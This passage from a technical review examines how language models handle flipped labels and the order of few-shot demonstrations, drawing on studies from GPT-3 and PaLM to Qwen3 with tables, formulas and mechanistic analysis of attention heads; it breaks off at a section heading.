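Larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with every label flipped. Its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7 per cent if it had always followed the flipped labels, so even this model sometimes answered according to the labels' ordinary meaning. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat, and often did not fall below 50 per cent even with every label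 flipped.

### Reaching chance and falling below it

None of the GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell below about 50 per cent accuracy. Wei and colleagues say that such models can remove the influence of word meaning but can't override it.

However, a model can score 50 per cent by guessing, by giving every query the same label, or by following the demonstrations on half of the queries and the ordinary meaning on the other half. In the last case, the pairing strongly affects its answers. The largest GPT-3 was already at chance on two of the datasets with correct labels, so its results on those two don't show how it responds to flipped labels.

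Scores well below 50 per cent are better evidence that a model follows the demonstrations. Their smaller flaw is that models sometimes answered with something other than one of the two labels, which counted as wrong. Mostly small models did this, so it is unlikely to explain a strong model's fall to 22.5 per cent.

Comparing flipped labels with unrelated ones helps to show what the smaller models lack. On the film reviews of SST-2, the mid-sized InstructGPT model text-curie-001 followed the demonstrated pairing 74 percentage points less often with flipped labels than with the unrelated labels "Foo" and "Bar". It could evidently work out the pairing, but didn't answer accordingly when the meaning of the label words contradicted it. The gap was smaller for the smallest and largest models, presumably because the smallest often did no better than guessing with either kind of label and the largest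 handled both.

One dataset, in which the task is to separate subjective from objective sentences, was an exception to the pattern. Accuracy on it fell in every model family and at every size as more labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the ordinary meaning of those labels guides the model only weakly, so even a small influence from the demonstrations is enough to change its answers.

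### Changing the balance by further training

Flan-PaLM is PaLM with added instruction tuning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that tuning. When all labels were flipped, PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Flan-PaLM followed the original labels more closely than PaLM did on every dataset and at every size.

The same training improved performance with unrelated labels. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion weights beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched the 62-billion one. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's use of both word meaning and the pairing of inputs with labels, but strengthens its use of word meaning more. This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, because OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and that model followed flipped labels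 well.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to restore Flan-PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels. They trained it further on few-shot prompts from 22 datasets, without instructions and with arbitrary symbols as labels, so that the model could solve each task only by using the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt. They drew the symbols from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. None of the training prompts had flipped labels. They tested the model on other datasets, with four demonstrations per class.

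They scored this test the opposite way from the earlier study, so 100 per cent means that the model followed the flipped labels every time. Before symbol tuning, the Flan-PaLM models scored far below 50 per cent. Symbol tuning raised the average by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one. That brought them roughly to chance, and well above it on three datasets. The models then followed flipped labels about as often as PaLM had before instruction tuning, or slightly more often, but on average they did not clearly override word meaning.

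Symbol tuning also improved the larger models by 1 to 4 points on ordinary, correct labels, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6 points with an instruction in the prompt and 7 without one. In the small model, part of the gain on flipped labels may therefore come from weaker use of word meaning. Since a few thousand steps of training changed the results on flipped labels this much without changing the models' size, size can't be the only factor in whether a model follows them.

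### An override rate that cannot rise above zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, claims that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meaning of label words. He tested eight models on eight classification tasks, with up to eight demonstrations in total. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

The definition guarantees this result. Let $y^*$ be the true label of a query, $\phi(y^*)$ the label that the flipped demonstrations would give it, and $\hat y$ the model's answer. The override rate is

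$$P\big(\hat y = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat y = \phi(y^*)\big).$$

The override rate counts only answers that equal both $y^*$ and $\phi(y^*)$, which is impossible because flipping always changes the label. The rate would therefore be zero for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly and also for one that ignored them. The same holds for the tasks with three or four labels, where flipping changes each label to the next one.

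A sensible override rate would be the share of answers equal to $\phi(y^*)$, which Krishna Kumar also reports under another name. On tasks with two labels it is 100 per cent minus the accuracy, because he leaves out answers that match no label. These are his accuracies on SST-2, in per cent, scored by the true labels:

| Model | 8 correct demonstrations | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
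| Llama 3.1, 8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, Instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral, 7B, Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

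With eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama gave the flipped label 62.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell by 29 points between four and eight demonstrations, with no sign of levelling off. Wei and colleagues' prompts had 32 demonstrations. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, so a model that followed the flipped labels had to go against both the instruction and the meaning of the words.

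The table supports the more modest claim that most of these models don't reliably follow eight flipped demonstrations when the prompt also describes the task. It agrees with the Flan-PaLM result in one respect, since the instruction-tuned Llama stayed closer to the true labels than its base version did. Size made no consistent difference, and among the three Gemma models, the middle-sized one followed the flipped labels least.

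### Mechanisms proposed for the effect

On the Bayesian view, flipped sentiment is another task, and consistent demonstrations should soon identify it. With the probabilities used earlier, each flipped demonstration favours the flipped task by 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats. Thirty-two of them add up to 70 nats, or odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1. A model that still answered by the ordinary meaning would need prior odds against the flipped task even greater than that. Small models probably don't add up the evidence this way, or extract much less of it from each demonstration.

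In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Danny Halawi and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, in which attention heads in late layers copy false labels from the demonstrations. Gao and Gao's reader heads, which copy the labels of demonstrations in the query's class, would also copy false labels when the labels are flipped. Copying explains how the flipped label can reach the answer. To explain the effect of size, we would also need to know what opposes the copied label in small models and why it fails to do so in large ones.

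Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, approached size mathematically. They replaced language with linear regression, in which every input is a vector and its label is $w \cdot x$, with a new random $w$ for each prompt. Their network is a single attention head without a softmax. Its "size" is $r$, the number of directions in the input that it can use, and they worked out the best possible network for each $r$. If the coordinates are the input's main directions of variation, ordered by their variances $\lambda_j$, the prediction for a query $x_q$ after $M$ demonstrations is

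$$\hat y = \sum_{j=1}^{r} v_j\, x_{q,j}\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_{i,j}, \qquad v_j = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_j + \sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations in the training prompts. A small network uses only the few directions in which inputs vary most, and a large one uses the minor directions too.

Random label errors then harm the large network more. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, direction $j$ adds $\sigma^2 v_j^2 \lambda_j^2 / M$ to the variance of the prediction. When the training prompts are long, $v_j$ is close to $1/\lambda_j$, so each direction adds about $\sigma^2/M$. A minor direction therefore adds about as much label noise as a major one, but much less information about the answer. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a two-layer transformer on a classification task, measuring size by the number of heads, and reported preliminary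 support from Llama models.

Flipping every label in the formula from $y_i$ to $-y_i$ changes the prediction from $\hat y$ to $-\hat y$, whatever the value of $r$. The smallest regression network follows flipped labels as completely as the largest, because $w$ and $-w$ were equally likely in its training and no label has a prior meaning. The regression theory offers a reason why larger models might be more sensitive to random labels, but it does not explain why small language models resist flipped ones.

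### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao measured the two opposing influences separately. They wrote prompts with 12 demonstrations about four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, and good or bad implied sentiment. They labeled the same sentences with symbols, rare words, ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", and the ordinary words flipped. For the flipped prompts, they counted the answer the demonstrations support as correct, so a positive margin means the model follows the demonstrations.

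Call the share of the margin that follows the demonstrations $R$ and the share that follows the ordinary meaning $P$. With ordinary labels the two work together, and with flipped labels they work against each other:

$$M_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P.$$

$R$ is half the sum of the two margins, and $P$ is half their difference. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives $R = 2.87$ and $P = 2.52$ after rounding. The 3-billion-parameter models SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 had similar values, with $R$ around 2.7 and $P$ between 2.2 and 2.7. With flipped labels, $R$ and $P$ nearly cancel, so accuracy near chance can result from two strong, opposing influences. This may have happened in some of the models whose accuracy Wei and colleagues measured at 50 per cent.

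Any two margins can be split this way, so the numbers alone don't prove that different components produce $R$ and $P$. Ablations give some evidence that they do. Removing the MLPs outside Gao and Gao's circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with ordinary label words but only 1.1 with symbols, so these MLPs probably produce much of $P$.

The demonstration part comes mostly from the same types of attention heads that handle meaningless labels like "foo" and "bar", but more heads contribute. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified with meaningless labels and replaced the other heads' outputs at the last arrow with those from another prompt. Only about a quarter of $R$ remained. They then looked for heads that matter when the label is a word and found 110 more. When they kept all 189 heads, $R$ fell by only 0.16 nats, whereas keeping a random set of the same size preserved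 none of it. They suggest that many heads can copy a word like "animal" to the answer, while few can copy an arbitrary token.

Some heads, called brake heads, write against a label, and removing them raises $P$. In all three models, removing the late heads outside the circuit raised $P$ by about 2 nats, which is causal evidence that part of the network suppresses the ordinary meaning of the label words.

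### The same measurements at four sizes

Gao and Gao repeated the measurements on four Qwen3 base models. They removed one head at a time, at the last position, in the upper half of each model. In the table, "readers" are heads whose removal lowered the margin averaged over all prompts, and "brakes on word meaning" are heads whose removal raised $P$. The totals are sums of the heads' individual effects. All effects and margins are in nats.

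| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Demonstration part, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Meaning part, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| $P/R$ | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Readers: number, total effect | 70, −2.08 | 48, −2.60 | 89, −4.69 | 103, −5.94 |
| Brakes on word meaning: number, total effect on $P$ | 23, +1.73 | 24, +2.06 | 54, +3.61 | 74, +4.03 |
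| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |

Both parts grow with size, but $R$ grows faster, so the flipped margin goes from roughly zero to clearly positive. The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working repeat signal, and larger models add no new kind of component. The strength of the repeat signal doesn't rise with size either. On this account, following flipped labels looks like a new ability only because the balance between two existing influences crosses zero.

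Gao and Gao single out the total for the brakes on word meaning as the only quantity that rises with the flipped margin at every size. But the readers' total also rises at every step, as do $R$ and $P$.

The brakes also grow no faster than what they suppress. If removing them all would raise $P$ by the total in the table, then without brakes $P$ would be 2.83, 3.64, 6.13 and 6.88 nats, of which the brakes suppress 61, 57, 59 and 59 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the effects of single heads need not add up when many are removed together, but it suggests that the brakes suppress about the same share of word meaning at every model size. They would still affect the result. If the brakes in the 8-billion model suppressed only 1.73 nats, as in the smallest model, its $P$ would be 5.15 and its flipped margin −1.25. But they would not explain why the result changes with size, so the change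 in the ratio of $P$ to $R$ must have another cause. The obvious candidate is the faster growth of whatever produces $R$.

The biggest increase in the brakes' total, from 2.06 to 3.61 nats, also coincides with a rise from 288 to 640 tested heads. Larger models may well get a stronger effect from having more heads. But the four models have only two layouts among them, so the comparison can't separate the number of heads from the number of weights or other consequences of size.

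Several predictions that Gao and Gao wrote down in advance failed. They expected the total effect of all brakes on the ordinary margin to rise with each increase in model size, but it fell from 3.76 nats at 4 billion weights to 3.27 at 8 billion. They predicted a negative flipped margin at 1.7 billion, but it was slightly positive, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The smallest model had a margin of 0.62 nats with rare words as labels, above the predicted maximum of 0.3. They also expected that adding the repeat signal at its natural strength to prompts without repeated labels would have a clear effect in every model, but it did not in the 4-billion one. These misses don't contradict the shift in $P/R$, but some concern the brakes, the part of the explanation with the weakest support.

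### The instruction-tuned model

Gao and Gao also tested the base model's 189 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, without searching again. Those heads alone kept 79 per cent of $R$, while a random set kept none, so instruction tuning had left much of the circuit usable.

Both parts of the margin were far larger than in the base model, with $R = 7.30$ and $P = 6.75$. Gao and Gao had expected only $P$ to rise. The flipped margin rose from 0.35 to 0.55 nats, and $P/R$ hardly changed, from 0.88 to 0.92. Removing the heads outside the circuit in layers 16 to 27 raised $P$ by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model. Gao and Gao infer that post-training made these heads suppress $P$ more strongly.

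A simpler change, multiplying every logit by the same factor, could produce much the same results. If training had multiplied them by about 2.5, the model would give the same most likely answers with more confidence, and $R$, $P$ and the effect of removing those heads would all grow by that factor. They grew by factors of 2.5, 2.7 and about 2.5, so the brakes may be no stronger relative to everything else.

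This model is also a poor guide to Flan-PaLM's behavior. Instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM clearly less likely than PaLM to follow flipped labels, but it barely changed the balance between $P$ and $R$ in Qwen3-4B. Explaining the Flan-PaLM result mechanistically would require a model in which instruction tuning raises $P$ much more than $R$.

### What the split implies for random labels

If random labels made $R$ cancel out completely, only $P$ would remain, and the margin for the true label in Qwen3-4B would fall from about 5.4 nats to about 2.5. Accuracy would barely change even though the margin had more than halved, because 2.5 nats still gives odds of 12 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

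This is an inference from the flipped-label results. Gao and Gao ran no prompts with random word labels. The inference assumes that the two influences add up, so that $P$ stays the same when the labels stop being consistent.

Individual prompts will have more right labels than wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose the demonstrations' contribution is proportional to the difference, so that $k$ right labels out of 12 give

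$$M_k = P + R\,\frac{2k - 12}{12}.$$

With the values for Qwen3-4B and labels drawn by coin toss, this predicts the following margins for the true label:

| Right labels out of 12 | Predicted margin (nats) | Chance of this draw |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.39 | 0.02% |
| 9 | 3.96 | 5.4% |
| 6 | 2.52 | 22.6% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 5.4% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| 0 | −0.35 | 0.02% |

For a prompt with average values of $R$ and $P$, the answer changes only when every label in the draw is wrong. Real queries vary, and those with a weak $P$ would be answered incorrectly with fewer wrong labels, which could explain the moderate accuracy losses on some datasets. The loss in margin would be $R$, which grows from 1.07 nats in the smallest model to 3.90 in the largest. This growth agrees with Kossen and colleagues' finding that larger models are more sensitive to random labels.

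Additivity could fail in at least two ways. First, a model might detect that the labels are random, as Kossen and colleagues suggested, and the margin would then fall below $P$. Second, random labels might help the model less than consistent ones do. Gao and Gao measured $P$ in prompts with 12 consistently labelled sentences, not without demonstrations, and those sentences may help the model recognise the task and apply the ordinary meaning of the words. We cannot tell from the split how much of $P$ depends on that help, or whether random labels would provide it equally well.

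Varying the number of correctly labeled demonstrations, as proposed earlier, would show whether the margins on Gao and Gao's word-label prompts follow the straight line the formula predicts.

### From 8 billion weights to 540 billion

The comparison within the Qwen3 family is good evidence that the balance between demonstrations and word meaning shifts with size, at least on these prompts. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because there are only four models and nearly every quantity in the table rises with size, so any of these quantities will correlate with the flipped margin. A stronger test would change one quantity and hold the others fixed, for example by amplifying the reader heads of the 0.6-billion-parameter model until $P/R$ fell to 0.73 and checking whether it then followed flipped labels as the 8-billion-parameter model does.

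Size also can't be compared across model families. In Wei and colleagues' study, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 only fell to chance with 32 demonstrations. Krishna Kumar tested the base Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and it went below chance on SST-2 with eight demonstrations. Qwen3-8B also leans towards the demonstrations, with a flipped margin of 1.05 nats. The datasets and prompts differ, so these results don't rank the models, but they make it unlikely that the number of parameters alone sets the threshold. The length of training and the training text probably matter too.

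The balance of $R$ and $P$ is a plausible hypothesis for the models in which Wei and colleagues discovered the effect. The fall in $P/R$ from 1.03 to 0.73 is in the direction that would let PaLM-540B follow flipped labels, and the same kinds of head may well be responsible. But a trend across four small models from another family can't establish this. PaLM-540B has more than 67 times as many weights as the largest model that Gao and Gao examined, and could have further mechanisms that the smaller ones lack.

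## Why the order of examples changes the answer

In 2021, researchers found that putting the demonstrations in a bad order could reduce a capable model's accuracy to chance, even though reordering them, unlike flipping their labels, does not conflict with what the model learned in pretraining.

### The first measurements

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations, two with each label. They used GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion. Some orders gave over 85 per cent accuracy and others about 50 per cent, which is chance.

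An order that suited one model often failed with another. One order scored 88.7 per cent with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next largest. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. With two examples of each label, the labels alone can appear in six sequences, and they found that none of these did well across models.

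They then used more sets of demonstrations on 11 datasets. Here are the mean accuracies on two of them, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | Subj (subjective or objective sentence?) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) |
| GPT-2, 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) |
| GPT-2, 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) |
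| GPT-3, 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) |
| GPT-3, 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) |

These standard deviations don't isolate the effect of order, because the demonstrations changed too. They are smallest when a model is guessing or makes almost no mistakes, so the 0.6 for the largest GPT-3 on SST-2 may partly reflect an easy task. The same model's results still varied a great deal on Subj.

Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. It helps to split the effect of an order into two parts. Let $s_\pi(q)$ be the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative" for query $q$ when the demonstrations are in order $\pi$. Then

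$$s_\pi(q) = s(q) + b_\pi + c_\pi(q),$$

where $s(q)$ is the average over all orders, $b_\pi$ is a bias that shifts every query equally, and $c_\pi(q)$ is whatever the order does to that query in particular. Suppose that $s$ is +1.5 for every good review and −1.5 for every bad one. A bias of 2 turns these scores into +3.5 and +0.5, so the model calls everything positive and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The model still separates good reviews from bad ones by 3 nats.

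*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) named two biases that come from the examples in the prompt. Majority-label bias favours the label that occurs most often in the examples, and recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. A prompt that ends with a negative example may therefore push the model towards "negative". Of the two, only recency bias can explain an effect of reordering, because reordering doesn't change how often each label occurs.

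That paper's remedy, calibration, corrects the output for a prompt's bias towards some answers. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the largest GPT-2, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely with the order of the examples. Either calibration estimated the bias $b_\pi$ badly, or the query-specific part $c_\pi(q)$ was also large.

Their remedy is also meant to correct unbalanced answers. They had the model write its own unlabelled test inputs, then preferred example orders that led it to use all the labels about equally often on those inputs. This raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 from 66.8 to 81.8 per cent, and the average relative improvement over all tasks was 13 per cent. Bias towards one label was evidently a large part of the problem.

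### Newer models and longer prompts

People who build few-shot prompts usually take more care over which examples to include than over their order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both choices on the same scale. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and tested each set in ten orders, giving 100 accuracies. They measured sensitivity to order as the standard deviation across orders, averaged over sets, and sensitivity to selection as the standard deviation across sets, averaged over orders.

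Across open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the sensitivity of accuracy to example order averaged 2.0 percentage points, and its sensitivity to example selection averaged 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than selection, at 2.3 points against 2.0. In grade-school arithmetic, selection mattered clearly more, at 2.2 points against 1.4.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more stable. In the Qwen2.5 family, order sensitivity fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion weights to 1.2 at 7 billion, but the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was more sensitive than the versions with 1 and 3 billion. The study also leaves out the largest commercial models of its time, so it can't show how much order affects the strongest models of 2026.

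A labelled development set helps to find a good order. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on such a set achieved over 98 per cent of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight. But the gain was specific to the dataset, as the best order for one set of mathematics problems did only about as well as an average order on another.

A spread of two points is far smaller than the drop to chance in 2021, but accuracy can understate the effect of order because two orders can produce the same number of errors on different questions.

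Whether adding demonstrations to a prompt makes their order matter more or less depends on the kind of task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 demonstrations and measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders. Earlier studies had found that order matters less in classification as demonstrations accumulate, and the standard deviation was also low in the classification tests here. On reasoning tasks, where each demonstration included a worked solution, the standard deviation grew with the number of demonstrations. This happened both in Qwen2.5-14B, which normally answers directly, and in Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning first.

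They interpret this as a sign that models learn procedures from worked solutions, so their order matters as it does in a course of lessons. In support, they arranged demonstrations so that the topic changed gradually from one to the next, which raised accuracy by up to 5.42 points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations.

The tasks in this comparison differ in several ways at once, though. A worked geometry solution was about 30 times as long as a demonstration from one of the classification tasks, and a small early difference has more chances to grow in a long written answer. A standard deviation estimated from five orders also has a typical error of about a third of its value.

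### What has to break the symmetry

A learner that treats its demonstrations as an unordered set would give the same answer for every order:

$$f\big(q;\, d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n\big) = f\big(q;\, d_{\pi(1)}, d_{\pi(2)}, \dots, d_{\pi(n)}\big).$$

Counting labels gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, and so does adding up the labels of similar sentences. A mechanism that explains order effects must therefore include a step where position matters.

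Transformers have two such steps. One is the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the model processes each demonstration using only the ones before it. "I left before the end" could be about a party if it comes first, but after three film reviews it's almost certainly about a film. Moving that sentence can therefore change what the model stores at its label token, as well as how strongly later heads attend to it.

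The other is position encoding, which gives attention heads information about where tokens are. Llama and Qwen models use a rotary version. It treats the query and key vectors as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $q$ and $k$ are one such pair from each vector, they contribute

$$\lvert q \rvert\, \lvert k \rvert \cos\big(\alpha + (m-n)\,\theta\big)$$

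to the attention score. Here $m$ is the position of the last arrow, $n$ that of the label token, $\theta$ a fixed angle per position, and $\alpha$ the angle between the two pairs before rotation. With $\alpha = 0$, the score falls as the label moves further away, at least for the first half-turn. With $\alpha = -90°$, it starts by rising. Training sets $\alpha$, so the same formula can produce a head that favours late labels or one that favours early ones.

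The mask and the position encoding thus make order effects possible without determining which order works best. The mask doesn't consistently favor early or late demonstrations, since late ones have more context but early ones can influence everything after them. Lu and colleagues found that the rankings of orders for the two GPT-3 models were almost unrelated even though the models have the same basic design, as one would expect if the best order depends on the trained weights.

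### When the mask does predict the better order

We can make a clear prediction from the causal mask about reordering parts of a prompt that do different jobs. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on four reading datasets, where each item has a passage, a question and four options. Accuracy averaged 69.3 per cent with the passage first and 54.5 per cent with it last, a gap of 14.7 points.

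When the passage comes last, the option tokens can't attend to it, so their representations contain no evidence about which option it supports. The model has to compare the passage with the options at the very end. With this order, accuracy was nearly the same as without any passage.

Ok and Lee tested this explanation in several ways:

- Blocking attention from the options to the passage, with the passage first, lowered accuracy to 42.5 per cent.
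- With the passage last, they replaced the option tokens' internal states with those from the passage-first prompt, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points.
- Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.
- The gap was 2.3 points in models that read the whole prompt with two-way attention before writing an answer, and close to zero in models with two-way attention throughout.

Forgetting does not explain the gap either, since models could repeat the options at least as accurately when the passage came last. Blocking attention hurt performance more than moving the passage to the end, so it probably disrupted something else as well. The two repairs recovered 41 and 56 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence that access to the passage matters, but part of the loss remains unexplained.

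This result concerns the order of blocks with different roles, such as a passage and the options. The demonstrations in the film prompt all have the same role. Each label follows its own review however the demonstrations are ordered, so the label token can always attend to it. Reordering changes only which other demonstrations the token can attend to. The mask is therefore a good reason to put a passage before the options, but not a general reason to prefer one order of demonstrations.

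Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in a fixed sequence and moved the whole group to different places in the prompt. Putting the group after the query changed over 30 per cent of answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. In that layout the query's tokens can't attend to the demonstrations, a limitation that reordering within the group wouldn't create.

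### Order as a test of the general theories

Order effects are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the Bayesian theory. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, the evidence for task $t$ is the product $\prod_i p(d_i \mid t)$, which doesn't depend on their order. If a model computed this product exactly, reordering the demonstrations would not lower its accuracy from 85 to 50 per cent.

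Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account allows order to have some effect through the jumps between demonstrations, but this effect should shrink as evidence for one task accumulates. This is consistent with many-shot classification, where accuracy varies little between orders, but not with Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where the variation stayed large with more demonstrations and sometimes grew.

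Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, approach the theory through a related requirement, the martingale property. Let $p_n$ be a model's probability that the next item is "positive" after $n$ items. Draw the next item from that prediction, append it to the prompt, and ask for a new prediction. For a Bayesian learner that ignores order, the new prediction must on average equal the old one:

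$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{n+1} \mid \text{first } n \text{ items}\,\big] = p_n.$$

If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after two heads and one tail is 0.6. Another head would raise it to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, so its average after the next flip is $0.6 \times 4/6 + 0.4 \times 3/6$, which is again 0.6. A model whose predictions drift on average when it reads its own samples can't be updating its beliefs in this Bayesian way.

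A model can pass the martingale test and still be sensitive to order. Suppose a learner initially predicts heads with probability 0.5 and updates by $p_{n+1} = 0.8\,p_n + 0.2\,x$, where $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. When the flips are sampled from its own predictions, its average prediction stays constant, so it has the martingale property. But its prediction is 0.48 after a head and then a tail, and 0.52 after a tail and then a head. Only a direct comparison of orders would reveal this recency bias.

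The gradient-descent theory has a similar problem. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all demonstrations before each step, so their order doesn't affect the result. Order does matter if gradient descent updates after each demonstration. For example, a model could predict one number $w$, starting from zero with a step size of 0.5. Training on the target +1 and then −1 gives $w = -0.25$, and the reverse order gives $w = +0.25$, so the result has the same sign as the last target.

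*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) directly compares in-context learning with gradient descent. In its order experiment, LLaMA-7B classified news articles from AG News, either with eight examples in the prompt or after training on those examples. The training used gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent, which updates on part of the data at a time, or Adam, another common optimiser. The researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to every token in its vocabulary for each order, then measured how much these varied across orders.

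In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the three training methods, and gradient descent became less sensitive as training continued. This is evidence against a close match between in-context learning and those methods, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The training also ran for up to 200 passes through the examples, which gave the model many chances to correct the influence of whichever example came last, while a transformer processes its prompt once. Training for a single pass, with an update after each example, would be a fairer comparison.

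### Heads that favour late labels

An attention head that copies labels to the answer would cause recency bias if it attended more to late positions. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed this mechanism in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* after studying GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama on sentence classification with the labels "foo" and "bar". In each model they found six heads that support "foo" and six that support "bar". The 12 heads together are about 1 per cent of all heads in Llama.

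They propose that these heads match and copy labels much as Gao and Gao's reader heads do. They attribute majority-label bias to the greater total attention a more frequent label receives, and recency bias to position encoding. In early layers, position encoding could let demonstrations close to the last position contribute more of their content to it. In later layers, it could raise the attention scores of nearby labels. Removing the influence of position from the selected heads reduced recency bias by 17 per cent, so most of the bias must arise elsewhere or persist in those heads despite the intervention.

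The design of the prompts weakens the evidence for matching. Every prompt had two demonstrations of one class, then two of the other, and then a query from the second class, so a model could have scored 100 per cent by repeating the last label. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped "foo" and "bar", attention to "bar" in the heads that support it rose by 91 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in GPT-J. But the swap made "bar" both the matching label and the most recent one, so either could have caused the rise.

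The ablations are similarly ambiguous. Zeroing the "foo" heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 86 per cent to almost zero when "foo" was correct, and raised it from 89 to 99 per cent when "bar" was correct, because without those heads the model answered "bar" nearly every time. The heads clearly control how much the model favours each label ($b_\pi$ above), but the ablations don't show that they determine which label fits the query.

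Gao and Gao found the same preference for late labels in the reader heads of Qwen3-4B. The readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label token to the last. A single reader favors the matching class by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, although the sharpest readers favor it more strongly. Position can therefore affect a reader's attention more than the content of the sentence does.

Suppose that a reader's scores rise by 0.6 nats in equal steps over the four labels of the film prompt, and that a matching label gets an extra 0.3. The table shows how much of its attention to labels goes to the right one for each label sequence:

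| Sequence of labels | Positive query ("foo" is right) | Negative query ("bar" is right) |
|---|---|---|
| foo foo bar bar | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| foo bar foo bar | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| foo bar bar foo | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| bar foo foo bar | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| bar foo bar foo | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| bar bar foo foo | 0.67 | 0.48 |

With "foo foo bar bar", the head copies slightly more of the wrong label when the query is positive. With the two sequences in the middle, it treats both labels almost equally. If the total rise stayed at 0.6 nats, going from 4 to 16 demonstrations would also cut the typical imbalance between the labels by more than half, which agrees with the many-shot results on classification.

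But such a recency bias also predicts that the middle sequences will do best in every model that has it. Lu and colleagues tested these six sequences, with positive and negative labels, and found that none was consistently best. So recency can't be the whole explanation for the 2021 models. Either other influences were as strong, or some models had weights that reduced or reversed the bias.

### Heads that push back

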